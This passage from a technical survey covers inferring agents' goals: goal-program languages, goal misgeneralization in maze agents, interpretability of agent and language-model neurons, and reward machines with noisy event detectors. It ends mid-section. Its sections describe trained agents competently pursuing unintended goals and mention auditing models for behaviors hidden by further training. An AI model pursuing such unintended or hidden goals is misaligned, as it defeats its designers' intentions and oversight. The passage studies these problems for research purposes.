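Davidson and colleagues wrote an interpreter that turns each program into a kind of reward machine and runs it on a recorded trajectory. The labeling function consists of a piece of code for each predicate. This code reads the simulator's record of where each object is in the room, so the interpreter doesn't have to recognize a ball in an image. Some predicates also need a threshold, such as a maximum distance for `adjacent`.

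The interpreter does not evaluate a few rare predicates because the group considered them too complex to implement for so few uses. In those cases, they tried to ensure that any errors would be missed events rather than false detections.

The recordings also let them check the translations, since players had a chance to try their own games. The 98 programs have 249 components, counting each preference and each setup condition. Of these, 226 were satisfied by at least one participant. The group judged 11 of the other 23 difficult but possible, and the remaining 12 depended on conditions that the interpreter does not implement. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one component of their own game and 56 satisfied all of them.

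This is decent evidence that the programs describe things people can do in the room. It is weaker evidence that they capture what each player meant, because someone who throws a ball into the bin satisfies part of many different games. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of reward design in robotics, explains more generally that a reward program can be precise and still favor the wrong behavior when the available variables leave out an important aspect of the task. A stronger check would be to have a second person translate the same descriptions independently, or to ask the players whether the program's score matched their own.

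### How the vocabulary came about

Davidson and colleagues began with the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard language for describing planning problems to a computer. They tried to translate the games directly into PDDL and departed from it when a game element had no clear counterpart. They looked for ideas that recurred in the descriptions, added each one to the language, then translated more games and revised the grammar again.

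The resulting language closely fits this room and these players. One predicate, `rug_color_under`, tests the color of the patch of rug beneath an object, and the programs refer to it 11 times. The language also has a type called `building` for any structure the player has built from blocks, although the simulator contains no such object. Starting from people's goals was a real advantage here, because a designer who looked only at the simulator's list of objects could easily have missed both.

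The group did not translate every game they received. They left out 22:

- 8 broke the rules of the task;
- 6 were duplicates;
- 6 were unclear or underspecified;
- 2 were too complex, one because it referred to the controls of the game interface and the other because it described several games or levels at once.

The rule-breaking games and the duplicates have little bearing on coverage, but the last two groups matter because they contain goals that people came up with and the language does not express. If the rule-breaking games and duplicates are set aside, the language covers 98 of the remaining 106 games, or 92%. Some of the six unclear games may have had no definite content to translate, but the stated reason for excluding them was that they required "too much subjectivity or interpretation", and a goal can also fall outside a vocabulary for that reason. The instructions had already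 filtered the goals by requiring a scoring rule.

### Generated games and their raters

The second half of the study uses the language to generate new games. The Goal Program Generator scores how human-like each candidate game is, based on 89 features such as the size of the game's program, whether it defines objects it never uses, and whether any participant ever satisfied its predicates. To weight these features, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each real game, each with a random part replaced, and trained the scoring function to rank the original above the copies. An evolutionary search then mutated and recombined programs, keeping the best one for each of 2,000 combinations of traits, such as how many throwing and stacking preferences a game has. The participants' games fall into only 47 of those combinations.

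The score matters because the grammar alone permits many incoherent programs. When Davidson and colleagues drew about 6.1 million programs at random from the grammar, with each rule as frequent as in the human games, only 11 passed a basic check for coherence. Anyone searching this language for an agent's goal would also face mostly incoherent candidates. The group suggests using goal programs as the prior in Bayesian goal inference.

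They then asked 100 people to rate games on scales from 1 to 5 without telling them where the games came from. A "matched" game has the same combination of traits as a participant's game, and an "unmatched" game has a combination that no participant used.

| Average rating | Participants' games | Generated, matched | Generated, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
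| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The main analysis found no significant difference between participants' games and matched games on any of seven questions. The unmatched games did worse on all three questions in the table, even after the ten lowest-scoring ones were excluded. Raters agreed with one another only slightly, which makes small differences hard to detect. In a second analysis that accounted for the programs' scores, participants' games were rated more human-like than matched games, but the difference was not quite significant (P = 0.056).

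The ratings provide little evidence about the vocabulary. Raters read English versions of the real games that GPT-4, a language model, had produced from the programs, rather than the participants' own words. This made the comparison fair, but anything lost in translating the participants' descriptions into programs was missing from the "real" games too.

### What the 20-game hold-out tests

To test the score on unseen data, the group set aside 20 of the 98 games at random and trained it on the other 78. The average score was 36.58 for the training games and 36.55 for the held-out ones, a difference well within chance. So the score does not just favor the games it was trained on, although in the journal version the group also interprets this experiment as a sign of possible overfitting and of the limits of using one score for all participants.

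All 20 held-out games were already programs in the language. Before the split, the group had read them, translated them and revised the grammar to accommodate them, so a game that could not be translated could not have been among the 20. The hold-out therefore tests whether the score generalizes to other programs in the language, but not whether the language has the predicates needed to express new games.

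### Measuring coverage

To test the language's coverage on held-out games, the designers would have to set some descriptions aside, unread, before writing the language. They would write it from the remaining descriptions and then freeze it. Someone would then translate the held-out games without adding to the language, and report how many could be translated completely, how many only in part and how many not at all.

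Davidson and colleagues counted abstract structures, meaning a temporal operator together with the predicates under it, whatever the objects. "The agent holds a ball at one moment" and "the agent holds a block at one moment" are the same structure. They found 126 structures. The five most common account for 47.5% of all occurrences, and 63 occur only once. They present this long tail as a sign of creativity, which it may well be, but it also suggests that people would ask for structures that don't appear in the 98 games.

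Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next item sampled will be of a kind not seen before. The chance is roughly the share of the sample made up of items whose kind appears only once. The 63 structures that appear only once account for about 12% of occurrences, so about one in eight structures in further games should be new.

New predicates should be needed less often than new structures, because many new structures would only recombine old predicates. Eight predicates on the list have four references or fewer, including `agent_crouches`, `broken` and `toggled_on`. If each of the eight came from a single game, the same reasoning predicts roughly eight new predicates in the next 98 games, or one for every twelve games. The figure would be lower if each came from several games, but the list counts references, not games, so it doesn't show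 how many games used each predicate. The estimate would apply only to similar people in the same room under the same instructions, and to the kinds of games that the group kept.

Coverage also depends heavily on whether it is measured over predicate references or whole goals, and coverage of whole goals is what matters for goal inference. For one calculation, Davidson and colleagues used a subset of 14 predicates that they say covers over 95% of references. (The counts in their list put it below 90%, partly because the subset omits `near`, with 63 references.) The programs average about 13 references each, so even at 95% coverage, if each reference had an independent 5% chance of falling outside the subset, only about half of the programs would be entirely inside it. Rare predicates probably cluster in a few unusual games, so the actual share of programs left out would be smaller.

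### A second environment

The same group has since used such programs to infer goals from behavior. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected 394 goals for a two-dimensional game in which the player launches a ball among bins, portals, magnets and conveyor belts. They kept the temporal operator `then` and several ways of counting from the bedroom study, but had to streamline the language and adapt it to the new environment. A language model drafted the translations of goals into programs, and the researchers checked and corrected them. Because participants had scored their own demonstrations, the researchers could compare each program's score with the player's, which was a better check than the bedroom study had.

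A shot consists of a power and an angle, so the group could simulate all 36,000 combinations of 100 powers and 360 angles and score each one under each goal. They smoothed the scores so that near misses received some credit, then converted them into the probability that a player with a given goal would take each shot. The method picks the goal under which a participant's demonstrations are most probable.

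The method did better than chance with every number of candidate goals from two to eight, and on every level of the game, though the researchers describe it as "far from perfect". The results show that hand-written programs can support inference from real human behavior. But the candidates always included the true goal, so it remains unclear how the method would behave with a goal that the language cannot express. The researchers also required goals to be objectively measurable, and they acknowledge that their basic terms may not match the ones people think in.

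### Goals that resist translation

Davidson and colleagues give "I want to do well in school" as an example of a goal with no obvious program. Doing well could mean high grades, learning a lot or pleasing one's parents, and the person with the goal may never have decided between them. The missing predicate `rug_color_under`, by contrast, was easy to define once someone had asked for it. Davidson and colleagues also mention subjectivity. Two listeners may understand the same description differently, so a single program cannot be right for both.

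They suggest translating such a goal into a probability distribution over programs, or into a program with random elements, to represent uncertainty about which definition a person has in mind. Every program in the distribution would still need predicates for grades, learning or approval, and a way to tell from observations when each predicate holds.

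## Maze agents that follow a colour channel

The players in the bedroom study described their goals in English, but a trained agent does not, so the observer has to choose the words. Tests of over a thousand agents that chase colored shapes through a maze have shown that color and shape can be the wrong words, even though they seem like safe choices.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. They call the training reward $R$ the intended objective, and the different reward $R'$ that the agent appears to optimize later its behavioral objective. An agent that walks efficiently to the wrong object has misgeneralized its goal,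 whereas one that gets stuck against a wall has lost its capability.

To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two probabilities for a trajectory $\tau$ in the new environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R' \in \mathcal{R}} p(\tau \mid R')\,\eta(R') \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d \in \Pi} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum runs over a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible goals and adds up the weighted probabilities of $\tau$ if the agent pursued each one. The right-hand sum runs over policies $d$, called devices, that need not pursue any goal. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. An agent has misgeneralized if it earns little of the intended reward and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the left-hand sum than under the right-hand sum. However, someone has to supply $\mathcal{R}$, and a competent agent whose real goal is missing from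 it may be mistaken for a device.

In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When the coin was moved, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Both "move right" and "move to the tall wall at the end" explain this behavior, so further tests were needed to favor the first description.

Another experiment tested whether an agent followed color or shape. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to it. They concluded that the agent had generalized by color rather than shape.

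### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) started from the same code and found that the agent's images did not always show the line or the gem. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so in many of the original tests the agent may have had no red line to reject. A labeling function that reads the game's internal records would still have marked the line as present.

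The researchers built a simpler maze environment with 5 by 5 mazes, no dead ends, and lines and gems in eight pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent was then tested on the same 1,000 new mazes.

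Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the length of an episode to check whether an agent was still competent, since a trained agent reaches an object in about 4 steps and a randomly moving one in about 96. They measured the agent's preference by the share of episodes in which it reached one object first. This share rarely gets to 100%, because an agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. When they paired the yellow line with an invisible object, an agent stepped on the invisible one first about 20% of the time, so they treat 80% as a full preference.

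With a yellow gem and a red line, most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study, though several had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, most agents were still competent, but many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their competence.

### Four words and three color channels

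Suppose an observer is inferring one agent's goal with four propositions: yellow, red, line and gem. The agent meets the yellow gem and the red line in ten mazes and takes the gem in eight. Given the 80% baseline, each gem choice has a probability of 0.8 under "seek yellow" and 0.2 under "seek a line". The ten choices therefore favor "seek yellow" by a factor of $4^6 = 4{,}096$. This factor is large, but it only compares goals the observer has listed (see "What a fixed set of propositions cannot express").

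In the second test, the agent chooses the green line over the yellow gem in eight mazes out of ten. These choices count against "seek yellow" by the same factor. "Seek a line" fits them, but it failed the first test. The observer can still fit both results by saying that the agent prefers lines unless they are red, in which case it prefers yellow things.

The patched hypothesis fits the two tests, but it wrongly predicts that the agent will also take a blue line over the gem. The vocabulary has no word for green or blue, so a green line and a blue line both get the label {line}.

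A better vocabulary may come from the agent's input, a colour image that reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green grids and zero in the blue grid.

| Object | Label in the four words | Color channels in which it is bright |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | {yellow, line} | red and green |
| Yellow gem | {yellow, gem} | red and green |
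| Red line | {red, line} | red |
| Green line | {line} | green |
| Blue line | {line} | blue |

In training, an agent could find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and the reward was the same. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that the random seed determined which it used. In a maze with a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes for the yellow gem. A green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training in that channel, so the agent goes for the line. A blue line is also invisible to it, so it should go for the gem again, contrary to the patched hypothesis. An agent that relies on the red channel can't see the green line, so it should go for the gem in that maze.

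"Bright in the green channel" is true of green, yellow, cyan and white things. English has no everyday word for that group, and an observer who thinks in ordinary color terms would probably not propose it. The three channel propositions can define yellow (red and green but not blue), but the original four words cannot define brightness in the green channel.

Brightness alone doesn't fully explain the agents' choices. The green line and the yellow gem are both bright in the green channel, so an agent that only wanted brightness there would have no reason to favor either. A strong preference for the line needs another explanation, such as its shape or the number of bright pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the misgeneralization mainly to color, and the channel explains which objects an agent can find. But "a line in the green channel" is probably a better goal hypothesis for many of these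 agents than "bright in the green channel".

### The regression and the outliers

An arbitrary choice of channel did not at first explain why so few agents in the first test preferred the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the cause was the textured backgrounds, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

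The agents then chose between a green line and a red one. On a black background, a red line is a yellow line with its green channel blanked out, so the choice shows which channel an agent depends on. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they used both channels.

If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. This pattern appeared in a linear regression across the agents, where the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$).

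Random error in the tests can explain little of the remainder, because with 1,000 mazes per agent it is at most about 1.6 percentage points for each measured preference. Some of the remainder may arise because preferences level off near 20% and 80%, which a straight line does not fit well. But some agents contradict the simple explanation. Agent-8894 (the number is its random seed) preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. If it used only the green channel, it could not have detected the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it learned both shape and color and that shape mattered more.

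In a control experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. This left only one colour channel to learn from, so they expected no misgeneralization. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers say they cannot explain it. One clue is that some of these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, so they stepped on the other line less often than they would by accident. They may have been avoiding it as if it were a wall. If so, these agents responded to the green channel as well as the red, and "red and not green" might describe their goal better than "bright in the red channel".

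To look for rare behavior, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Most of the oddities they list occurred once or twice:

- Agent-439 was the only one that stayed highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.
- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.
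- Agent-2505 was highly competent with every pair and had no color preference.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines had a single pure color, but had a strong liking for purple lines.

No single goal hypothesis fits all 512 agents, although the designer gave them the same task and training procedure. An observer's findings about one agent may not apply to another, because retraining with a different seed may produce a different goal.

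### Beyond one maze

Photographs rarely contain objects that are bright in only one or two channels, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that the channel effect may occur only in toy problems. They also expect agents in richer environments to have real preferences between colour and shape, which their small mazes may be too uniform to produce. The more general point should still apply outside toy problems. Training can leave several features equally good, and the one the network learns to use may not match a human word.

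The preference for colour doesn't carry over to Brown and Young's agents, whose behaviour depended more on shape. Their mazes had no object that combined two channels as yellow does. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their result describes a tendency across many training tasks and can't show how much agents trained on the same task would differ.

Their data also give a rough measure of what a vocabulary of colours and shapes leaves out. They scored models by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between predicted and actual choices that is zero for a perfect match. Random guessing scored 0.368. They then gave each agent a separate value for each of four colours and six shapes, and added the two to get an object's value. The best possible fit with this model was 0.125. Giving each of the 24 objects its own value lowered the score to 0.092. Some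 of that improvement comes from having more numbers to fit, but it suggests that agents sometimes value a combination, such as a red cross, differently from the sum of its parts.

Training on one feature also changed how much an agent valued another, which the paper calls feature confusion. The paper's model of how training shapes preferences scored 0.151 when it allowed for this effect and 0.177 when it did not. The features that people name are therefore not fully separate for the agent.

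### Reading predicates from the network

Examining an agent's network might show which features it uses when its behavior can't. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 region. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

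In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to pursue the cheese when it was closer, so neither "seek cheese" nor "seek the corner" adequately describes its behaviour alone.

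Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network. Each layer of this kind of network produces a stack of grids of numbers, known as feature maps (or channels, though these are different from colour channels). About halfway through, there are 128 maps of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers inspected them visually and found 11 that had high values at the position of the cheese, so each of these maps works like a detector for "the cheese is here".

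To test whether the agent used these maps, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the values of the 11 maps from that run into its run on the first. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. When they set just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value in one map, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze.

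Changing the supposed predicate changed the behavior, which is much better evidence than a correlation, but the evidence is incomplete. The 11% shows that the maps carry some other information, and moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 maps, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The researchers also knew about the cheese before they started. If the agent had been following brightness in one color channel, a search for maps that track "yellow" might have found some without revealing what the agent was following.

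Later studies of similar agents have found predicates that a designer would be less likely to list:

- *Directions to move.* In the same cheese network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* identifies maps near the output that amount to "go up" or "go right". They lead to the cheese when it is in the training region and often to the top-right corner when it is not.
- *Future events.* *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A high value at some position in one of its maps means that if a box is there, the agent will push it in a particular direction.
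- *Levels of activity.* *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studies an agent that collects a blue, a green and a red key and then a gem. The thesis found no separate map for each target. The same maps were active for all of them, at different levels.

The level of activity affected which key the key-collecting agent took first. When all the keys were freely available, it took the blue one first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer made it take the green one first 94% of the time. The proposition "the current target is the green key" would then correspond to a range of values across many maps, and someone would have to find the thresholds. But shifting a whole layer is a crude intervention, and according to the thesis, it may not work through the agent's usual mechanism.

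Researchers have also decoded such information from language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes, small models trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map from an agent moving around a grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and its goal. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map. However, researchers have to propose a predicate before they can train a probe to test for it.

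Such an analysis can also produce false positives. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social emotions in a dead fish. The paper points out that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Anyone who claims to have read a predicate from a trained agent should therefore run the same analysis on an untrained copy.

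### Whether one neuron carries one concept

Reading out a vocabulary would be easier if each unit of a network stood for one thing. Researchers now disagree about whether this is true of the neurons in language models, each of which outputs a single number. Early work found neurons that responded to seemingly unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to separate the mixture into cleaner features.

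In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this had been a mistake. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, and estimates that in one open model about 90% of cases have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as "one thing". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself". This history explains the grouping, but few people would have included such a grouping in a list of predicates.

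In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write a short description of what makes each neuron fire. Another model could use these descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. The paper also acknowledges that some neurons have unrelated functions.

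Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, look instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on mentions of the Gospel writer John. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. An automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

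Goal inference needs evidence of both when a neuron fires and how it affects the output. An observer would use the first to tell when the proposition holds and the second to tell whether the agent acts on it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried neurons as ready-made detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that further training had hidden in a model, which is closer to finding an unlisted goal.

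Even if every neuron is readable, a language model has a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each word or word fragment for its predictions to stay almost the same. From the smallest to the largest model in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. No search over temporal formulas could handle a vocabulary of that size.

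One way to shorten the list is to keep only the neurons that cause the behavior being studied. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an automated method for tracing such neurons and found that they give as compact a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders. The tracing has to start from a behavior someone has already observed, so for the maze agents, someone would have had to think of the green line first.

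## Event detectors that make mistakes

An observer can be misled even when its vocabulary contains every proposition that a goal depends on, because the detectors may assign those propositions the wrong truth values. A camera-based detector may classify a vase as a coffee cup, or miss a cup behind someone's arm. Several methods now track or learn goals despite such errors.

### One detection of a rare event

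Suppose that an agent gets coffee at 5% of the moments in a recording. A detector catches 90% of these events and gives a false alarm at 5% of the other moments. In 1,000 moments there are 50 coffees, of which the detector catches 45, and the other 950 moments produce 47.5 false alarms on average. When the detector fires, the probability of coffee is therefore

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.045}{0.0925} \approx 0.49$$

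This detector is right at about 95% of all moments, but slightly more than half of its detections are false because coffee is rare. Most propositions in a goal language are similarly rare. Parac and colleagues give an example from OfficeWorld in which two of the 108 cells have coffee machines. Even if a detector is 99% accurate both on cells with coffee and on cells without it, one detection raises the probability of coffee only to 0.65.

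### How a wrong label stays in the machine

A reward machine remembers, so one wrong label can affect everything that follows. In the Coffee task from "Observations, propositions and goal hypotheses", different errors do different damage:

| Error | True labels | Detected labels | Final machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| False coffee | {}, {office} | {coffee}, {office} | $u_A$: success without any coffee |
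| Missed coffee | {coffee}, {office} | {}, {office} | $u_0$: a real delivery doesn't count |
| False decoration | {}, {coffee}, {office} | {decoration}, {coffee}, {office} | $u_R$: permanent failure |

Long episodes make this worse. If the detector has a 5% chance of falsely reporting coffee at each step, independently of the other steps, an agent that walks around for 20 steps without finding coffee has a 64% chance of getting at least one false coffee label.

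One remedy is to accept a label only if its probability exceeds a threshold. But with a threshold of one half, the detector above would never register a coffee, because a detection raises the probability only to 0.49. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) tested thresholds on the Coffee task with detections that were right 80% of the time. Agents did well with a threshold of 0.7 but learned nothing with 0.9, because no detection reached it.

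### Keeping a belief over machine states

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as a partially observable decision process, in which an agent has to act without seeing the full state. The hidden state is a pair $(s, u)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $u$ is the state of the reward machine. The designer supplies the reward machine, and the agent gets observations and the output of an imperfect detector. The agent never sees the true labels, but it receives the true rewards during training.

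They prove that replacing one detector with another leaves the best possible behavior unchanged, because a detector only processes observations that the agent already has. A good detector just makes that behavior easier to learn. They compare three ways of using one:

- *Naive* tracking treats the detector's predicted label as true and moves the machine accordingly.
- *Independent belief updating* keeps a *belief*, meaning a probability for each machine state, and revises it at every step.
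- *Temporal dependency modelling* uses a model that predicts the belief directly from the whole history. In the larger experiments this is a neural network with memory.

Independent belief updating follows the formula

$$B_t(u) = \sum_{u',\,\ell} B_{t-1}(u')\; P_t(\ell)\; \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u', \ell) = u]$$

Here $B_t(u)$ is the belief in machine state $u$ at time $t$, $P_t(\ell)$ is the detector's probability for the label $\ell$, and the last factor is 1 if that label moves the machine from $u'$ to $u$ and 0 otherwise. The formula treats every step as a new, independent chance for the event to happen, although it looks like ordinary probability.

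Li and colleagues show the consequence with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't tell gold from worthless iron pyrite, and it assigns one cell a 0.3 probability of containing gold. After the robot digs there once, its belief that it has gold is 0.3. After a second dig in the same cell, the formula gives $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, and after $k$ digs it gives $1 - 0.7^k$. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so the belief should stay at 0.3.

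The coffee detector has the same problem. If it fires twice while the agent stands in one cell, the formula raises the belief from 0.49 to 0.74, which is correct only if the two moments were separate opportunities to get coffee. If whatever triggered the first detection, coffee or a vase, was bound to trigger the second, the second adds no evidence and the belief should stay at 0.49. If the two readings are independent checks on a single fact, Bayes' rule gives 0.94.

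The formula also can't be used to correct a belief that a later observation shows was wrong. Suppose the event had a 0.5 probability at the first step, and the next observation proves that it never happened. If the machine has no transition back from the state it enters after the event, the belief in that state can't drop below 0.5, whatever the detector reports next.

### Miners, drivers and cleaners

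Li and colleagues tested the trackers in the mine and three larger environments. For the larger ones, they trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behavior with the correct labels attached. In Traffic Light, the agent collects a package and returns home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light, which it can't see when driving in reverse. In Kitchen, it has to make sure that three chores are done, but can't tell which ones need doing until it enters the room. These agents learned very different habits:

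| Environment | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | digs up nearby pyrite and goes to the depot | digs in the same cells again and again | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside | enters and does the chores |

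In Kitchen, each chore has a one-third chance of being done at the start. Independent updating counts that chance again at every step, so after ten steps outside, the belief that a given chore is done has risen to 98%. The agent then has no reason to go in. Naive tracking succeeds there by luck, because it assumes that every chore still needs doing.

In the fourth environment, a robot has to touch a pillar of a named color, with 18 possible colors. Agents learned the task with each of the three trackers, although only temporal modelling followed the machine's state accurately on random trajectories. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents compensated by moving closer to a pillar when it was unclear whether they had reached it, which someone inferring another agent's goal from recordings can't do.

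In every environment, agents using temporal modelling learned about as fast as an agent with the true labels and earned similar rewards. Agents with memory but no access to the machine made little progress. This is strong evidence that modelling the dependence between errors is worthwhile. However, the method needs training histories marked with the correct machine states, and the resulting model works for only one machine. In goal inference, the observer doesn't know which machine is correct and would need a separate model for each candidate. Storing one probability per cell, as Verginis and colleagues do, avoids double counting without such training, but it is practical only when there are few distinct states.

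### Uncertain traces as weighted examples

Parać and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, learns the reward machine from uncertain labels. Parac and colleagues published an extended version in October 2026, which works as follows:

1. The method uses Bayes' rule to turn each detector reading into a probability, given the detector's error rates and how often the event occurs.
2. It draws ten possible traces from each episode. For every proposition at every step, it flips a coin weighted by that proposition's probability. It then deletes empty labels and immediate repeats.
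3. It marks each sampled trace with the episode's outcome: success, failure or unfinished. The method assumes that it knows this outcome with certainty.
4. It merges identical examples and adds up their weights, scaling them so that common outcomes don't drown out rare ones.
5. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, searches for the machine with the lowest score, which is the machine's length plus the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.

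Suppose a successful episode contains one coffee detection and a later office detection, each with probability 0.9, and ignore the small probabilities elsewhere. About 81% of the sampled traces are {coffee}, {office}. Another 18% have only one label, and 1% have neither. The correct sequence has the most weight, and the learner can treat the rest as errors. If both probabilities were 0.49, only 24% of the samples would contain both labels, and the correct sequence would no longer have the most weight.

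While it learns, the agent uses the current machine and maintains a belief over the machine's states with the independent updating formula. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of update with measured true and false positive rates for labels from a vision-language model.

After each episode, Prob-IRM compares the final belief with the known outcome. If the belief gave that outcome a probability $p$, the error is $-\log p$. When the average error since the last update exceeds 0.6 (a typical $p$ below about 55%), the method runs ILASP again. It waits a minimum number of episodes between updates and accepts a new machine only if its score is better. The agent then starts learning its policy from scratch.

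A trained agent tends to repeat one route, so its recent episodes may no longer show other ways to succeed or fail. To keep that knowledge, Prob-IRM generates extra examples from the current machine and gives them a quarter of the normal weight.

### Partial credit for a probable coffee

The belief also determines the agent's reward. At each step, the agent earns the increase in its belief that it has succeeded, minus the increase in its belief that it has failed. It also gets a bonus for progress:

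$$r_s = \gamma \sum_u B_{t+1}(u)\,\Phi(u) - \sum_u B_t(u)\,\Phi(u)$$

The value $\Phi(u)$ is the number of machine states minus the shortest distance from $u$ to the accepting state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. If a Coffee machine has four states and can reach success only through the "coffee collected" state, $\Phi$ is 2 before the coffee is collected and 3 after. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent receives a bonus of $0.99 \times 3 - 2 = 0.97$ when it is certain that it has collected coffee, and about 0.46 when a detection raises its belief to 0.49. An unreliable detector therefore gives the agent some guidance, and the bonus for a single false alarm is smaller than the bonus for coffee collected with certainty. Parac and colleagues' own Coffee machine also has a direct move from the start to success, for a label that contains both coffee and office. The start is then as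 close to success as the "coffee collected" state, so $\Phi$ is 3 in both and the agent receives no bonus for collecting coffee.

### What counts as an 80% detector

Both versions of the study define noise by how often a detection is right. The 2024 version uses 90%, 80% and 50%, and the 2026 version uses 90% and 80%. The detectors are more accurate on individual cells than these figures suggest, because few cells contain coffee. With two coffee machines among 108 cells, a detector must be about 99.5% accurate, both on cells with coffee and on cells without, for 80% of its detections to be right. Even the 50% setting requires about 98% accuracy. These detectors give far fewer false alarms than the one at the start of this section.

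In the main tests, only the detector for the first required event made mistakes (or the first two, when the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order). The 2026 version compared Prob-IRM with ISA, an earlier learner that ignores noise, and with a recurrent neural network that has memory but no machine. Three tasks are in OfficeWorld. The other three are in WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving colored balls. With noisy detectors, the results were:

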